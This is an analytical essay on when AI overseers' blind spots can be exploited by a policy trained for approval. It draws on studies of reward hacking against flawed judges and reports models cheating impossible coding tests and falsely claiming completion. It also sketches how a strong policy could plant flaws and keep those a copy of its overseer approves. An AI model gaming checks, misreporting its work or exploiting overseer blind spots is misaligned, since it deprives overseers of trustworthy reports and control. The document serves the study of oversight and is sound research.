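The budget can also be the number of input bits an overseer looks at, instead of computation. Kumar takes s to be at least the number of bits in the input, so that the overseer can read all of it, but a person reviewing a large codebase can't do that. Blanc and colleagues point out that the lemma also holds when the overseer can look at only a limited number of bits but can think about them without limit. This is a reasonable model of a reviewer who opens ten files out of a thousand.

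Random variation in a person's verdicts isn't a problem, because an overseer that flips coins does no better on average than it would with the best fixed outcome of those flips. Drift is harder to handle, because if a reviewer's standards loosen over an afternoon, the verdict no longer depends on the output alone. We could include the reviewer's recent cases in x, but that would change the inputs and the distribution D, and with them δ and H.

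The analogy is weakest in its assumption that every overseer in the class errs on at least 1% of cases. A circuit that nobody would know how to find could violate this assumption even if every overseer that anyone can build satisfies it. For people, the class has no clear boundary, since what a human could judge in an hour depends on training and tools that perhaps nobody has tried. Anyone who applies the lemma to human overseers has to say which humans they mean, and then defend the 1% minimum for all of them and for committees of them.

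### A region without a theme

A hard-core set need not correspond to a topic, such as tax law or timing-dependent bugs, as the phrase "blind spot" suggests. Suppose one output in a hundred is bad, at random, and nothing an overseer can compute within its budget separates the bad outputs from the good. The best it can do is approve everything, which gives an error rate of 1%. All the bad outputs, together with an equal number of good ones picked at random, form a hard-core set. Yet an auditor who sorts the overseer's errors by subject, length or date would find a 1% error rate in every category.

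The same overseer can be described as having a little error everywhere or as having all its error in one set. These descriptions differ only if someone can recognize the set without already knowing the right answers, and the lemma doesn't guarantee that anyone can.

Casacuberta and colleagues show that hard-core sets of this form are quite general. For any f, easy or hard, some combination of overseers that takes little computation sorts the inputs into a limited number of groups. Inside each group that isn't too small, the overseers can barely distinguish f from a coin biased to match f's average in that group. If 10% of a group's outputs are bad, the group has its own hard-core set, containing the bad outputs and about as many good ones, or 20% of the group in total. If a group is entirely good or entirely bad, its hard-core set is empty.

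This version doesn't assume a floor on the failure rate, but the average share of the less common answer in each group plays the same role. One possible overseer sorts each output into its group and returns the group's more common answer, so its failure rate equals that average. If every overseer errs on at least 1% of outputs, the average is therefore at least 1%, and joining the groups' hard-core sets gives an ordinary H of density 2% or more.

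Overseers can recognize the groups, so the groups may well have themes. But which outputs within a group belong to H depends on the truth, which the overseers can't see. A developer therefore can't count on avoiding H by keeping the policy away from a difficult subject.

### Dense in one distribution only

H makes up 2% of D, but it could make up all of another distribution or none of it. The floor is also specific to D. D may be hard to identify. Researchers can always find out which questions trained debaters ask a judge by running the debaters, but according to the UK AISI post, they may not know the natural distribution on which they trust the judge.

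For an overseer, D can change when a better policy replaces an older one. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge each other's solutions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors didn't simply come from harder problems. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make arithmetic errors, while strong models more often made one early mistake and reasoned consistently from it, which is harder to spot.

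Nobody had trained Qwen3-32B to fool this judge, yet changing the author alone raised false approvals from 32% to 83% of wrong solutions. A developer who measures an overseer on one policy's outputs should expect both the failure rate and any hard-core set to differ for the next policy.

### Clusters that need no lemma

An overseer's errors can also cluster for ordinary reasons, such as a bug in the code that extracts answers. If its assumptions hold, the lemma adds an explanation of why swapping in a similar overseer doesn't help, since any replacement within s′ will also be right on at most 55% of H.

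Some of the clusters researchers have found would disappear with a different checker. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. In each condition of one batch, between 68 and 75 of 222 programs rejected everything they were given, right or wrong, and these programs produced 93.3–95.5% of all the false rejections. They are broken, and repairing them would remove the cluster.

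The survey by Gupta and Joshi cites another case, involving automatic checkers that compare a model's final answer with an answer key. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had a small model answer mathematics questions eight times each, producing 24,998 complete groups of eight. The intraclass correlation of the checkers' errors was 0.53. This measure is zero if errors on the eight answers are unrelated, and one if the checker is always wrong on all eight or on none. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers with that correlation provide about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent answers.

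The correlation was close to zero for answers with units written out in words, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Xin warns that it may partly reflect how difficult each question is. This matters less when the aim is to find clusters, because errors that gather on difficult questions are a cluster too. The overseer in the running example is wrong on 45% of H and about 0.3% of everything else. If all eight answers to a question fell on the same side of the boundary, its errors would have an intraclass correlation of about 0.33 even if they were independent within each question. A more serious concern is that Xin calculated the correlation from the checkers' verdicts and the answer key, without human labels, so some of the errors may not be real.

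Xin used human labels to compare the checkers, and the clusters of errors shrank when the checker changed. On a sample of short numerical answers, exact text matching agreed with the human labels 76% of the time, and a checker that compared numerical values agreed 99% of the time. For answers with written units, the figures were 60% and 100%. If a slightly better program that uses about the same compute removes the errors, they don't come from a hard-core set.

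The clustering by difficulty that Gupta and Joshi report looks harder to remove. In the experiments, which Zhou and colleagues ran with GPT-4o as the judge, it rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Zhou and colleagues rated each problem by how often their 15 models solved it and sampled 5,000 correct solutions from each quarter. Models seldom produce correct solutions to the hardest problems, so these equal samples overstate how many of these rejections a user would see.

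In their written reasoning, the judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a judge that got the problem wrong would reject a correct solution. This may be one cause of the false rejections. In the hard set, 39.1% of them contained a mistake in the judge's own working.

Replacing the judge made little difference on hard problems. On mathematics problems that the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% even as the judges became better at solving problems. GPT-4o was also little more useful than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B for filtering solutions to the hardest problems. A hard-core set with γ at 15% would produce roughly this pattern. But 15 models are a tiny part of any class of overseers, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether some combination of them would do better. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. If judges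 fail because they can't solve the problems, a judge that can solve them may not have the same blind spot.

On hard multiple-choice reasoning problems, some judges did worse than chance, which can't be the result of a hard-core set. Zhou and colleagues explain these scores using questions with three options. A judge that always settles on a wrong option rejects every correct answer. It also accepts about half of the wrong answers, because the other model chose the same wrong option about half the time. In this extreme case, the judge is right on none of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Reversing its verdicts would raise this to 75%, so a simple overseer can beat guessing on those problems.

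GPT-4o's steep rise in errors also concerns only false rejections. For most of the judges, the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty, so the figures don't establish that false approvals are concentrated on the same problems. The exceptions were two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict. They caught a smaller share of the wrong solutions to hard problems than to easy ones, so their false approvals became more common as the problems got harder.

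## Whether an optimizing policy could find the region

A hard-core set H contains only about 2% of ordinary outputs, which limits the damage it can do while the policy's outputs stay ordinary. Training for approval could move far more of the policy's outputs into H. This depends on how often the policy already produces outputs in H, whether the overseer approves them more often than the policy's other work, and whether the policy can predict which verdicts in H are wrong. The lemma doesn't cover training, so we have to derive the answers from its numbers. In the running example, every overseer errs on at least 1% of D, those within the smaller budget s′ are right on at most 55% of H, and the overseer in use errs on 1.2% of outputs.

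### How soon outputs land in H

If the policy's outputs follow D at the start, each has a 2% chance of lying in H, and the chance that at least one of n outputs does is 1 − 0.98^n. This chance is about 50% at n = 35 and 95% at n = 150. A training run as large as those by Lyu and colleagues, with 256 answers at each of 300 steps, would produce about five answers in H per step.

A region of density one in a billion is much harder to hit. It takes about 690 million outputs to have an even chance of landing in it once, and a run of 76,800 answers would miss it more than 99.99% of the time.

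The difference matters because reinforcement learning builds on what the policy already produces. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training on yes/no rewards as a kind of natural selection among types of output, in which a type whose share starts at zero stays at zero. Language models seldom give a string a probability of exactly zero, but a string that never appears in training is never rewarded. This protects an overseer against very rare blind spots, at least until training on similar outputs makes them more common, but not against a set as large as H.

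KL divergence measures the distance differently. A policy that moves entirely into H, keeping the proportions that outputs there had under D, makes each of them 50 times as likely. Its divergence from D is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats. Moving only half of the outputs into H gives a divergence of about 1.3 nats. By the standard formula, best-of-n selection reaches 3.9 nats at about n = 135. A cap on divergence low enough to keep the policy out of H would therefore also rule out fairly ordinary amounts of selection.

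For the region of density one in a billion, the divergence is 20.7 nats. This is only about five times the divergence for H, although finding the region takes about 20 million times as many samples.

### Blind spots in the question and in the answer

These figures assume that the policy could choose any input in H. But an input x consists of a task and an output, and the policy usually controls only the output.

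If H contains 2% of the possible answers to every question, the policy can move entirely into H with a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from where it started. If H instead contains every answer to 2% of the questions, and someone else picks the questions, then 2% of the policy's outputs lie in H and training can neither raise nor lower that share. In general, the share of outputs in H can't exceed the share of questions that have at least one answer in H.

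A blind spot can also depend on both the question and the answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics checkers that found one accepting answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A policy can't choose to receive such questions, and to miss by one deliberately it would need to know the right answer, which would win approval anyway. The policy therefore gains little by exploiting the flaw, although training won't correct it if it miscounts by one on these questions. A blind spot for a lone opening brace is much easier to exploit, because the policy can write one in reply to anything.

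Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that how often an error occurs matters less than whether a policy can learn to trigger it. By that standard, blind spots in the answer are more dangerous than blind spots in the question, because the policy chooses its answers. But the distinction weakens as policies gain more control over their work. An agent that decides which experiment to run or how to divide up a programming job picks some of its own questions, and so do trained debaters.

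### What a policy gains by entering H

Training for approval draws a policy into H only where the overseer approves outputs in H more often than honest attempts at the task. Suppose the overseer approves half of the outputs in H. On a task where it approves 90% of honest attempts, moving into H would lower the policy's approval rate by 40 percentage points. On a task where it approves 10% of them, moving into H would raise the rate by 40 points.

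A region of the same size where the overseer approves everything, including every bad output, would attract the policy much more strongly. To compare the two, suppose that the policy can choose how often to enter a region but not which outputs to produce inside it, and that developers subtract 0.1 times the KL divergence from the reward. The formula for the best policy under such a penalty then gives these shares of outputs in a region that starts at 2%:

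| Approval rate of honest attempts | Final share in H, where the overseer approves half | Final share in a region where it approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.04% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% | 75% |
| 10% | 53% | 99% |

The policy has an incentive to avoid H on easy tasks and to seek it on hard ones. It has an incentive to seek the region of guaranteed approval on every task where honest attempts sometimes fail.

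The training runs by Lyu and colleagues fit this comparison. One judge accepted a certain pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's ordinary outputs, and the pattern didn't spread. Policies exploited their judges only on hard problems, where the judges rarely accepted ordinary attempts.

Moving into H can improve a policy's outputs. About half of H is good, so a policy that gets 10% of a task right would produce better work by moving into H in the proportions of D. Quality falls when the overseer is lenient in H. Suppose it approves 90% of H, and honest attempts are both good and approved 80% of the time. Moving into H then raises approval by 10 points but lowers the share of good outputs from 80% to about 50%.

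On hard tasks, this probably overestimates how often the policy's outputs are good. Good and bad outputs are evenly split across H as a whole, but a policy that can't do a task will mostly produce the bad ones. The lemma doesn't limit how many of those the overseer approves, because they aren't a representative sample of H.

Once the policy is in H, further training does little to improve its work. In the model by Rad and colleagues, the direction of training depends on the share of good outputs the overseer approves minus the share of bad outputs it approves. Good outputs gradually take over if this difference is positive, bad outputs take over if it is negative, and the policy drifts if it is zero. When half of H is good, the lemma limits the difference to between −10 and +10 percentage points for any overseer within s′, compared with 100 for a perfect one. A policy whose outputs are half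 bad therefore improves at most about a tenth as fast as it would under a perfect overseer, and at worst it slowly deteriorates.

### Why a weak policy can't pick out the false approvals

A policy would do the most damage if it could produce only the outputs in H that the overseer approves by mistake. These make up 20–30% of H when the overseer approves half of it, so their density in D is about 0.5%. Restricting itself to these outputs would take the policy about 5.3 nats, only 1.4 more than restricting itself to H. But a policy with a small enough budget can't compute which outputs they are.

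To see why, let h be the overseer and suppose that someone has a predictor P, which looks at an output x and guesses whether h is wrong about it. We can turn P into a new overseer g as follows:

- If P predicts that h is right about x, g returns the verdict h(x).
- If P predicts that h is wrong about x, g returns the opposite verdict.

P is right about the error exactly when g is right about the output, so the two have the same accuracy on H. The size of g is the combined size of h and P plus a few gates. If that total is within s′, then by the lemma g is right on at most 55% of H, so P is also right about the overseer's errors on at most 55% of H.

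The same holds for approvals alone, with a slightly weaker limit. Let a be the share of H that h approves, and let P be right about a share α of those approvals. On the outputs that h rejects, either keeping its verdicts or reversing them all is right at least half the time. An overseer that does the better of these, and uses P on the rest, is right on at least (1 − a)/2 + aα of H. This can't exceed 1/2 + γ, so

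α ≤ 1/2 + γ/a,

which is 60% when the overseer approves half of H.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Given whether the answer is correct, systematic errors depend on the question and the answer, while random errors don't. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. The errors in H are systematic, because the same output always gets the same verdict, but a policy within the budget can predict them hardly better than if they were random.

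The limit holds however long developers train the policy, because it applies to every circuit within the size bound, including the best one that any training run could find. Only the computation that the finished policy uses on each output matters. But the size bound has to cover the overseer as well as the policy, and policies usually have more computation than their overseers. A policy that can work out the truth on H can find every error there by comparing the truth with a copy of the overseer's verdict. The proof therefore gives no protection in the case that worries people most, a weak overseer checking a strong policy.

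Even a weak policy has a way around the proof, which concerns outputs sampled from H, because a policy writes its own outputs and making a flaw can be far easier than finding one. The policy can write a correct program and then change one line so that the program fails on some rare input, which gives it a bad output without having to judge anything. With a copy of the overseer, it can then keep the flawed programs that the overseer approves. The lemma doesn't rule this out, because programs made this way need not be distributed as D is on H.

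Training for approval gives a policy no reason to find the region where the overseer errs, since a false approval earns the same reward as a true one. Telling them apart matters if bad outputs take less effort to produce, or if the policy has some aim that a bad output serves.

### Whether anyone can recognize H

A policy could also try to recognize H without predicting the errors inside it, but in some cases no efficient procedure can do this. *Hardness Self-Amplification from Feasible Hard-Core Sets* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2022) describes an example by Reingold, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan in which each input independently has a 1% chance of being bad. Any given set that covers at least 1% of inputs is so large that its share of bad inputs is almost certain to be very close to 1%, and there are far too few small circuits for any of them to recognize an exception. A hard-core set has to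 be about half bad, so no small circuit can recognize one.

Reingold and colleagues also proved that a recognizable region exists under a weaker requirement, which is that overseers do no better there than by always giving the more common answer. That answer may be right nearly all the time. With δ at 1%, up to 99.5% of the region could be good. Hirahara and Shimizu point out that the circuit that recognizes this region is always larger than the overseers for which the region is hard. With γ at 5%, it is about 200,000 times larger, ignoring constant factors. An overseer may therefore be unable to recognize its own blind spot even though a stronger policy can.

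A policy within the larger budget s could make only limited use of such knowledge. In the running example, the overseer errs outside H on at most 0.3% of D. Suppose we combine it with two procedures, one that recognizes H and one that judges the outputs in H, and leave all other outputs to the original overseer. The combination is itself an overseer, so if it fits within s, it must err on at least 1% of D. At least 0.7% of D must then be errors in H, which is 35% of H. Recognizing H and judging it with more than 65% accuracy therefore takes more than the budget s.

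Knowing whether an output is good makes it much easier to tell whether it lies in H. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) build a hard-core measure of density 2δ from a forecast of how likely each output is to be good. The forecast must be calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the outputs it rates 90% likely to be good are good. It must also be right on average, in a weighted sense, about the groups of outputs that overseers can pick out. Computing it takes on the order of 1/(γ²δ²) overseers, or about four million in the running example.

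Among outputs that the forecast rates 90% likely to be good, a balanced measure can give each bad one a weight of 1 and each good one a weight of 1/9, so that the two kinds have the same total weight. Someone who has only the forecast knows that an output's weight is either 1 or 1/9, but has to know whether the output is good to tell which.

Hirahara and Shimizu use the same dependence on the truth to define a feasible hard-core set. An ordinary hard-core set defeats overseers that have no information about where it lies. Hirahara and Shimizu wanted a set that would also defeat overseers that can ask whether any given output belongs to H. They couldn't prove that such a set exists, but they could prove it for overseers that ask only about outputs whose quality a small circuit can already compute. In slides on the same result, Shimizu (2022) describes the truth about an output as the key that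 unlocks the question of whether it belongs to H.

The proof uses boosting. Whether an output belongs to the set at a given round depends on how many earlier committee members were right about it. An overseer that knows the truth about the output can run those members and count, so it gains nothing from being told whether the output is in the set. A reviewer could therefore have a list of thousands of settled cases, each marked as inside or outside the blind spot, and still do little better than guessing on the unsettled cases in H. By the argument about predicting errors, a weak policy with the same list couldn't pick out the overseer's mistakes either.

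The guarantee is too weak to apply to real overseers. The set has density δ instead of 2δ, and the smaller budget shrinks exponentially in some power of 1/(δγ). In the running example, 1/(δγ) is 2,000. Even if the power were only one, the guarantee would cover overseers that ask just three questions only if their budget were smaller than s by a factor of more than e^2000. Hirahara and Shimizu leave open whether a better proof could reduce this loss.

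### Selection concentrates errors without a search

H can dominate the mistakes that get through without any of this. Suppose the policy never changes and people use whatever the overseer approves. If 10% of a batch of one million outputs is bad, H contains between 9,000 and 11,000 of the 100,000 bad outputs.

As before, an overseer that approves half of H lets through between 4,000 and 6,000 of the bad outputs there, and it makes at most 3,000 errors elsewhere. H therefore accounts for at least 57% of the false approvals (4,000 of 7,000), and for all of them if the errors outside H are all false rejections. The overseer has removed more than 90% of the bad outputs, and most of those left are in H, the 2% of outputs that it can't judge.

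Best-of-n selection takes this further when the blind spot covers whole tasks. Suppose that H consists of all the answers to 2% of tasks, and that the policy gets half of its answers right on every task. Before selection, 2% of its wrong answers are in H. The system then draws many answers to each task and submits a random one that the overseer approves. Outside H, about 0.3% of submissions are wrong if the overseer errs equally often on right and wrong answers. Inside H, between 40% and 60% are wrong, provided that the overseer approves a similar share of answers to each task. H then contains between 73% and 80% of the remaining errors, although it still contains only 2% of the submissions. Selection removes almost all the errors outside H, but drawing more answers doesn't help inside it.

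### Whether optimization hides mistakes from reviewers

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes a similar argument about safety research. It considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research into whether the next generation of agents is safe. People then combine the results into an overall assessment of the probability that the next agent isn't covertly pursuing its own aims. The paper argues that this assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

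The paper's argument starts from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. If developers train agents on human feedback about such tasks, the agents learn to produce work that looks right to reviewers. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. In most fields, later work would expose them, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

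The hard-core model supports the claim about concentration. In the batch of one million, a single round of approval, with no training, raised H's share of the bad outputs from about a tenth to more than half. The number of bad outputs also fell from 100,000 to at most 9,000, so concentration is compatible with far fewer mistakes. Whether that is an improvement depends on how people use the results. Someone who needs most of the outputs to be right is much better off, but if a safety assessment depends on a few crucial judgments that happen to lie in H, the person relying on it has gained almost nothing and may trust those judgments more because the rest of the work is so good.

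The model gives less support to the idea that training will make the remaining mistakes increasingly hard to spot. A policy within the smaller budget can't target the false approvals in H, and it has no incentive to enter H on tasks where honest work succeeds. Once it has learned to avoid rejection, further training in H will change it little. For mistakes to keep getting harder to spot, either the policy must be stronger than its overseers or honest work must seldom win approval. Both conditions are quite plausible for research on systems more capable than people.

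"Systematically flawed" judgment is also a different problem from a hard-core set, and in some ways a worse one. An overseer within s′ is still right at least 45% of the time on H. Reviewers who share a bias that leads them to approve most bad work of some kind can do much worse than that. Work of that kind is then more like the region of guaranteed approval, and optimization pushes policies toward that region far more strongly than toward H. Unlike a hard-core set, though, such a bias may be easy to fix once somebody notices it.

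The same applies to what the paper calls alien mistakes, which don't resemble human ones. Its example is an agent that names a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers may overlook the file name, but a simple program could check for it, so this kind of mistake doesn't come from a hard-core set. Because agents can make such mistakes, a failure rate measured on human research may not hold for their work.

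The paper relies mainly on argument. Its closest evidence comes from impossible coding tasks, where honest work can't win approval. Two models from the first half of 2026 were tested on such tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. These figures fit the prediction that policies stop working honestly where honest work isn't rewarded. They can't show that mistakes concentrate where reviewers miss them, because the developers caught the cases they reported.

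## What happened when language models were trained against fallible judges

The calculations so far predict that a policy will move into a region its overseer approves half the time only if honest attempts win approval less often, and that it won't learn which outputs there the overseer approves by mistake. Nobody has tested these predictions on a hard-core set, because nobody can identify one in a real overseer. But researchers have trained language models against judges whose flaws they had planted or measured beforehand. The results show which flaws a policy finds and how much an accuracy test would have revealed about them.

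### Errors a policy can trigger

Gupta and Joshi sort the errors in their 58 studies by how far a policy can exploit them. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and a model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%, so not every model tolerates this much error. False approvals that the policy can learn to trigger do far more damage.

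Much of the evidence for this distinction comes from Egashira and colleagues, who started with a checker that was always right and added one kind of error at a time. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimals for 500 steps of 256 answers each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
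| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Approves half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Approves any answer within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Approves any answer containing a certain polite opening | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Approves any answer containing a certain programming word | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With the programming word, the policies learned to write a snippet of code and make up its output, rather than just adding the word to their usual working. The polite opening did less harm because it can precede a correct solution, but it still caused a drop of more than 20 points. Once the checker approves everything a policy writes, right answers no longer get more reward than wrong ones.

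The initial error rate was a poor guide to these outcomes. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. At the start, it made fewer false approvals than a checker that accepted them on both sides, yet the policies trained against it ended up worse.

Two other quantities predicted the result better: how often the policy produced the trigger before training, and the trigger's conditional advantage. Conditional advantage measures how much better or worse than average the outputs containing the trigger are, according to the true answers. For example, two three-word phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The first appeared in 12.8% of the policy's initial outputs, and rewarding it drove accuracy down to 2%. The second appeared in 5.9%, and accuracy rose to 89%, as if the flaw weren't there.

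A third model, already tuned to follow instructions, never wrote the programming word. It trained about as well under the flawed checker that had ruined two other policies as it did under a perfect one.

### A flaw that works half the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the programming-word flaw less reliable. When the checker approved wrong answers containing the word 80% of the time, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the flaw, and their accuracy rose almost as it had under a perfect checker.

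If an overseer within s′ approves half of a hard-core set H, the limits derived earlier imply that it approves between about 44% and 56% of the bad outputs there. For a policy, writing a bad output in H is therefore like using a trigger that works about half the time.

The approval rates explain the result fairly well. A policy that gives up on arithmetic and relies on the word wins approval about 50% of the time, whereas Qwen's honest attempts could eventually win it 86% of the time. At 80% reliability, the two strategies win approval almost equally often, and the Qwen run at that setting began to collapse but recovered after about step 100.

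But honest attempts started with a success rate of around 20%. If the task had been too hard for the policy to improve at, a flaw that worked half the time would have kept yielding more than twice as much reward as honest work. The experiment therefore supports the prediction for tasks that a policy can learn, but doesn't test it for tasks that a policy can't learn.

Gupta and Joshi write, without naming a particular flaw, that a false approval that works only half the time isn't exploited. They attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends only on the true answers, so making a flaw less reliable doesn't change it. In the experiments, the claim held for the programming word but not for the other flaws. With the polite opening and the near misses, lower reliability reduced the damage without removing it. A policy loses nothing by using the opening, since right answers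 that contain it still always win and wrong ones now win half the time.

H is different because good outputs there also win only about half the time, so the reward hardly favours right answers. The half-reliable opening still leaves a gap of 50 percentage points between right and wrong answers. The reward therefore gives a policy that can do the task a stronger incentive to avoid H.

The unreliable flaw worked or failed at random each time, but an overseer with fixed verdicts makes the same mistake whenever it sees the same output, so a policy could try to learn those mistakes one by one.

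Yue and Vance (2026) tested almost exactly this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 training runs, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know." The reward was 1 for an approved answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know." Each run normally used 750 questions, each asked about five times, and ended with a test on about 750 others.

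In twelve of the runs, the grader used a hash, a function that turns text into an effectively arbitrary number, to choose which 35% of wrong answers to approve. The approvals followed no visible pattern, but the same wrong answer to the same question always got the same verdict. After training, the grader approved 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions and 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance.

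The models had memorized individual mistakes and learned nothing that would help them find others. This agrees with the earlier proof that a weak policy can't predict an overseer's errors on H, but it doesn't test the proof directly, because a short program can compute a hash and the models only failed to learn it. The result also shows that a policy that sees the same tasks repeatedly in training can collect false approvals on them, even if those approvals follow no pattern.

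### Predicting which flaw a policy exploits first

Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the policy produces it, times the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it, times the number of answers per training step. In one of their runs, which had 256 answers per step, one pattern made up 2.13% of the policy's answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of about 3.3 wrongly rewarded answers per step. A second pattern made up 0.59% of answers and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern earlier, although the judge accepted the second at a higher rate.

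The study used a single policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 14 families of degenerate answers that earlier work had shown to fool judges. The judges checked mathematics answers, usually against a reference answer. The policy almost never produced these degenerate answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues mixed each family into its fine-tuning data at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%, rotating the rates so that a family's frequency didn't depend on how easily it fooled the judge.

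They then ran 36 main training runs of 300 steps with seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of them, and the pattern that the policy produced most often was exploited first in only 2.

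AUROC measures how well a score separates the patterns that policies exploited from the rest. It is the chance that a random exploited pattern scores higher than a random unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure had an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the judge's acceptance rate alone and 0.847 for the policy's frequency alone. The judge's ordinary accuracy, on the assumption that less accurate judges are easier to exploit, had an AUROC of 0.379, which is worse than guessing. The comparison is a little unfair because accuracy gives one number per judge and can't rank patterns within a run.

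A more accurate judge can be exploited more often. Extra training as a verifier raised one judge's balanced accuracy from 0.933 to 0.979. On hard problems, policies exploited the retrained judge in all three runs, but the original in only one of three. The extra training also made the judge far more likely to accept some of the degenerate answers.

The predictions also held up in new runs. In six runs with only two seeded patterns, which made up 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning data, exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited every time. In four others, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure predicted correctly in three.

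Without seeding, no policy exploited its judge within 300 steps. The 19 degenerate answers in 174,760 mentioned earlier correspond to an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepts them all, and in the main runs no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited. Policies typically collected a few hundred wrongly rewarded answers before exploitation began. At 0.03 per step, collecting 300 would take 10,000 steps. A much longer run might lead to exploitation, and so might a short run whose fine-tuning data happened to contain the pattern.

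As mentioned earlier, exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in which set of problems they used. In seven pairs the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems alone, and in none on the easy problems alone. At the start, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of all answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. Because the algorithm compares answers to the same problem, an accepted trick counted about 2.6 times as much when most other answers failed. (The two sets also came from different sources, which may account for some of the difference.)

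An even better score, with an AUROC of 0.993, was the pattern's approval rate minus the approval rate of the policy's ordinary answers. This difference determines whether a policy gains by entering H.

If 2% of the policy's answers lie in H and the judge approves half of them, a step of 256 answers contains about 2.6 approved answers from H. That exposure is above the 1.92 at which exploitation began, which suggests that training would teach the policy to exploit H. On the hard problems, answers from H would also earn reward more often than honest answers, which earned it about 20% of the time.

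But this treats H as a single pattern. Training can make the outputs in H more common as a group only if they share something that the policy can reproduce. If H consists of a thousand unrelated kinds of output, each has an exposure of about 0.003 and may never become common. Training could therefore leave a large blind spot unexploited because its outputs have nothing in common, while outputs from a smaller one with an obvious trigger come to dominate.

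A region that wins approval half the time could also lose out to one that wins approval more often. In six of the runs, a second pattern spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once the first pattern fills most of the policy's answers, its approval rate no longer beats the average, so only a pattern with a higher rate can grow. If the policy can also reach a region where approval is guaranteed, it may only pass through H on the way there.

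### Wrong answers that look like ordinary work

Judges that had a reference answer were fooled mostly by strange outputs. Without a reference answer, a judge has to decide whether a solution looks right, and ordinary mistakes can get through.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. The judges saw only the problem and the proposed solution. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it approved 80% of correct answers at the start, then tracked its false approval rate, the share of wrong answers it approved. The later rates below are from steps 101–150.

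| Judge | Policy | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Accuracy on new problems, before → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

Across all 12 pairings of a judge and a policy, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. The judges' approval of the same answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Under the weakest judges, approval reached nearly 100% while accuracy fell.

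The last row probably overstates the damage, because the automatic scoring misread some correct answers as wrong. In a sample of 50 answers from that pairing that the 7B judge had approved and the scoring had marked wrong, 12 were correct.

To check whether the judges caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with true labels as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.9), which is compatible with no improvement. We can therefore say that a correct reward would have helped where the judges didn't, but only for the larger policy.

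A developer watching accuracy on the training data could easily have missed the problem, because it rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge, it rose from 24% to 39%. In the pairings that Wang checked, the policy had mostly become more consistent. Its random samples came to resemble the answer to which it already assigned the highest probability, and that answer was correct no more often than before.

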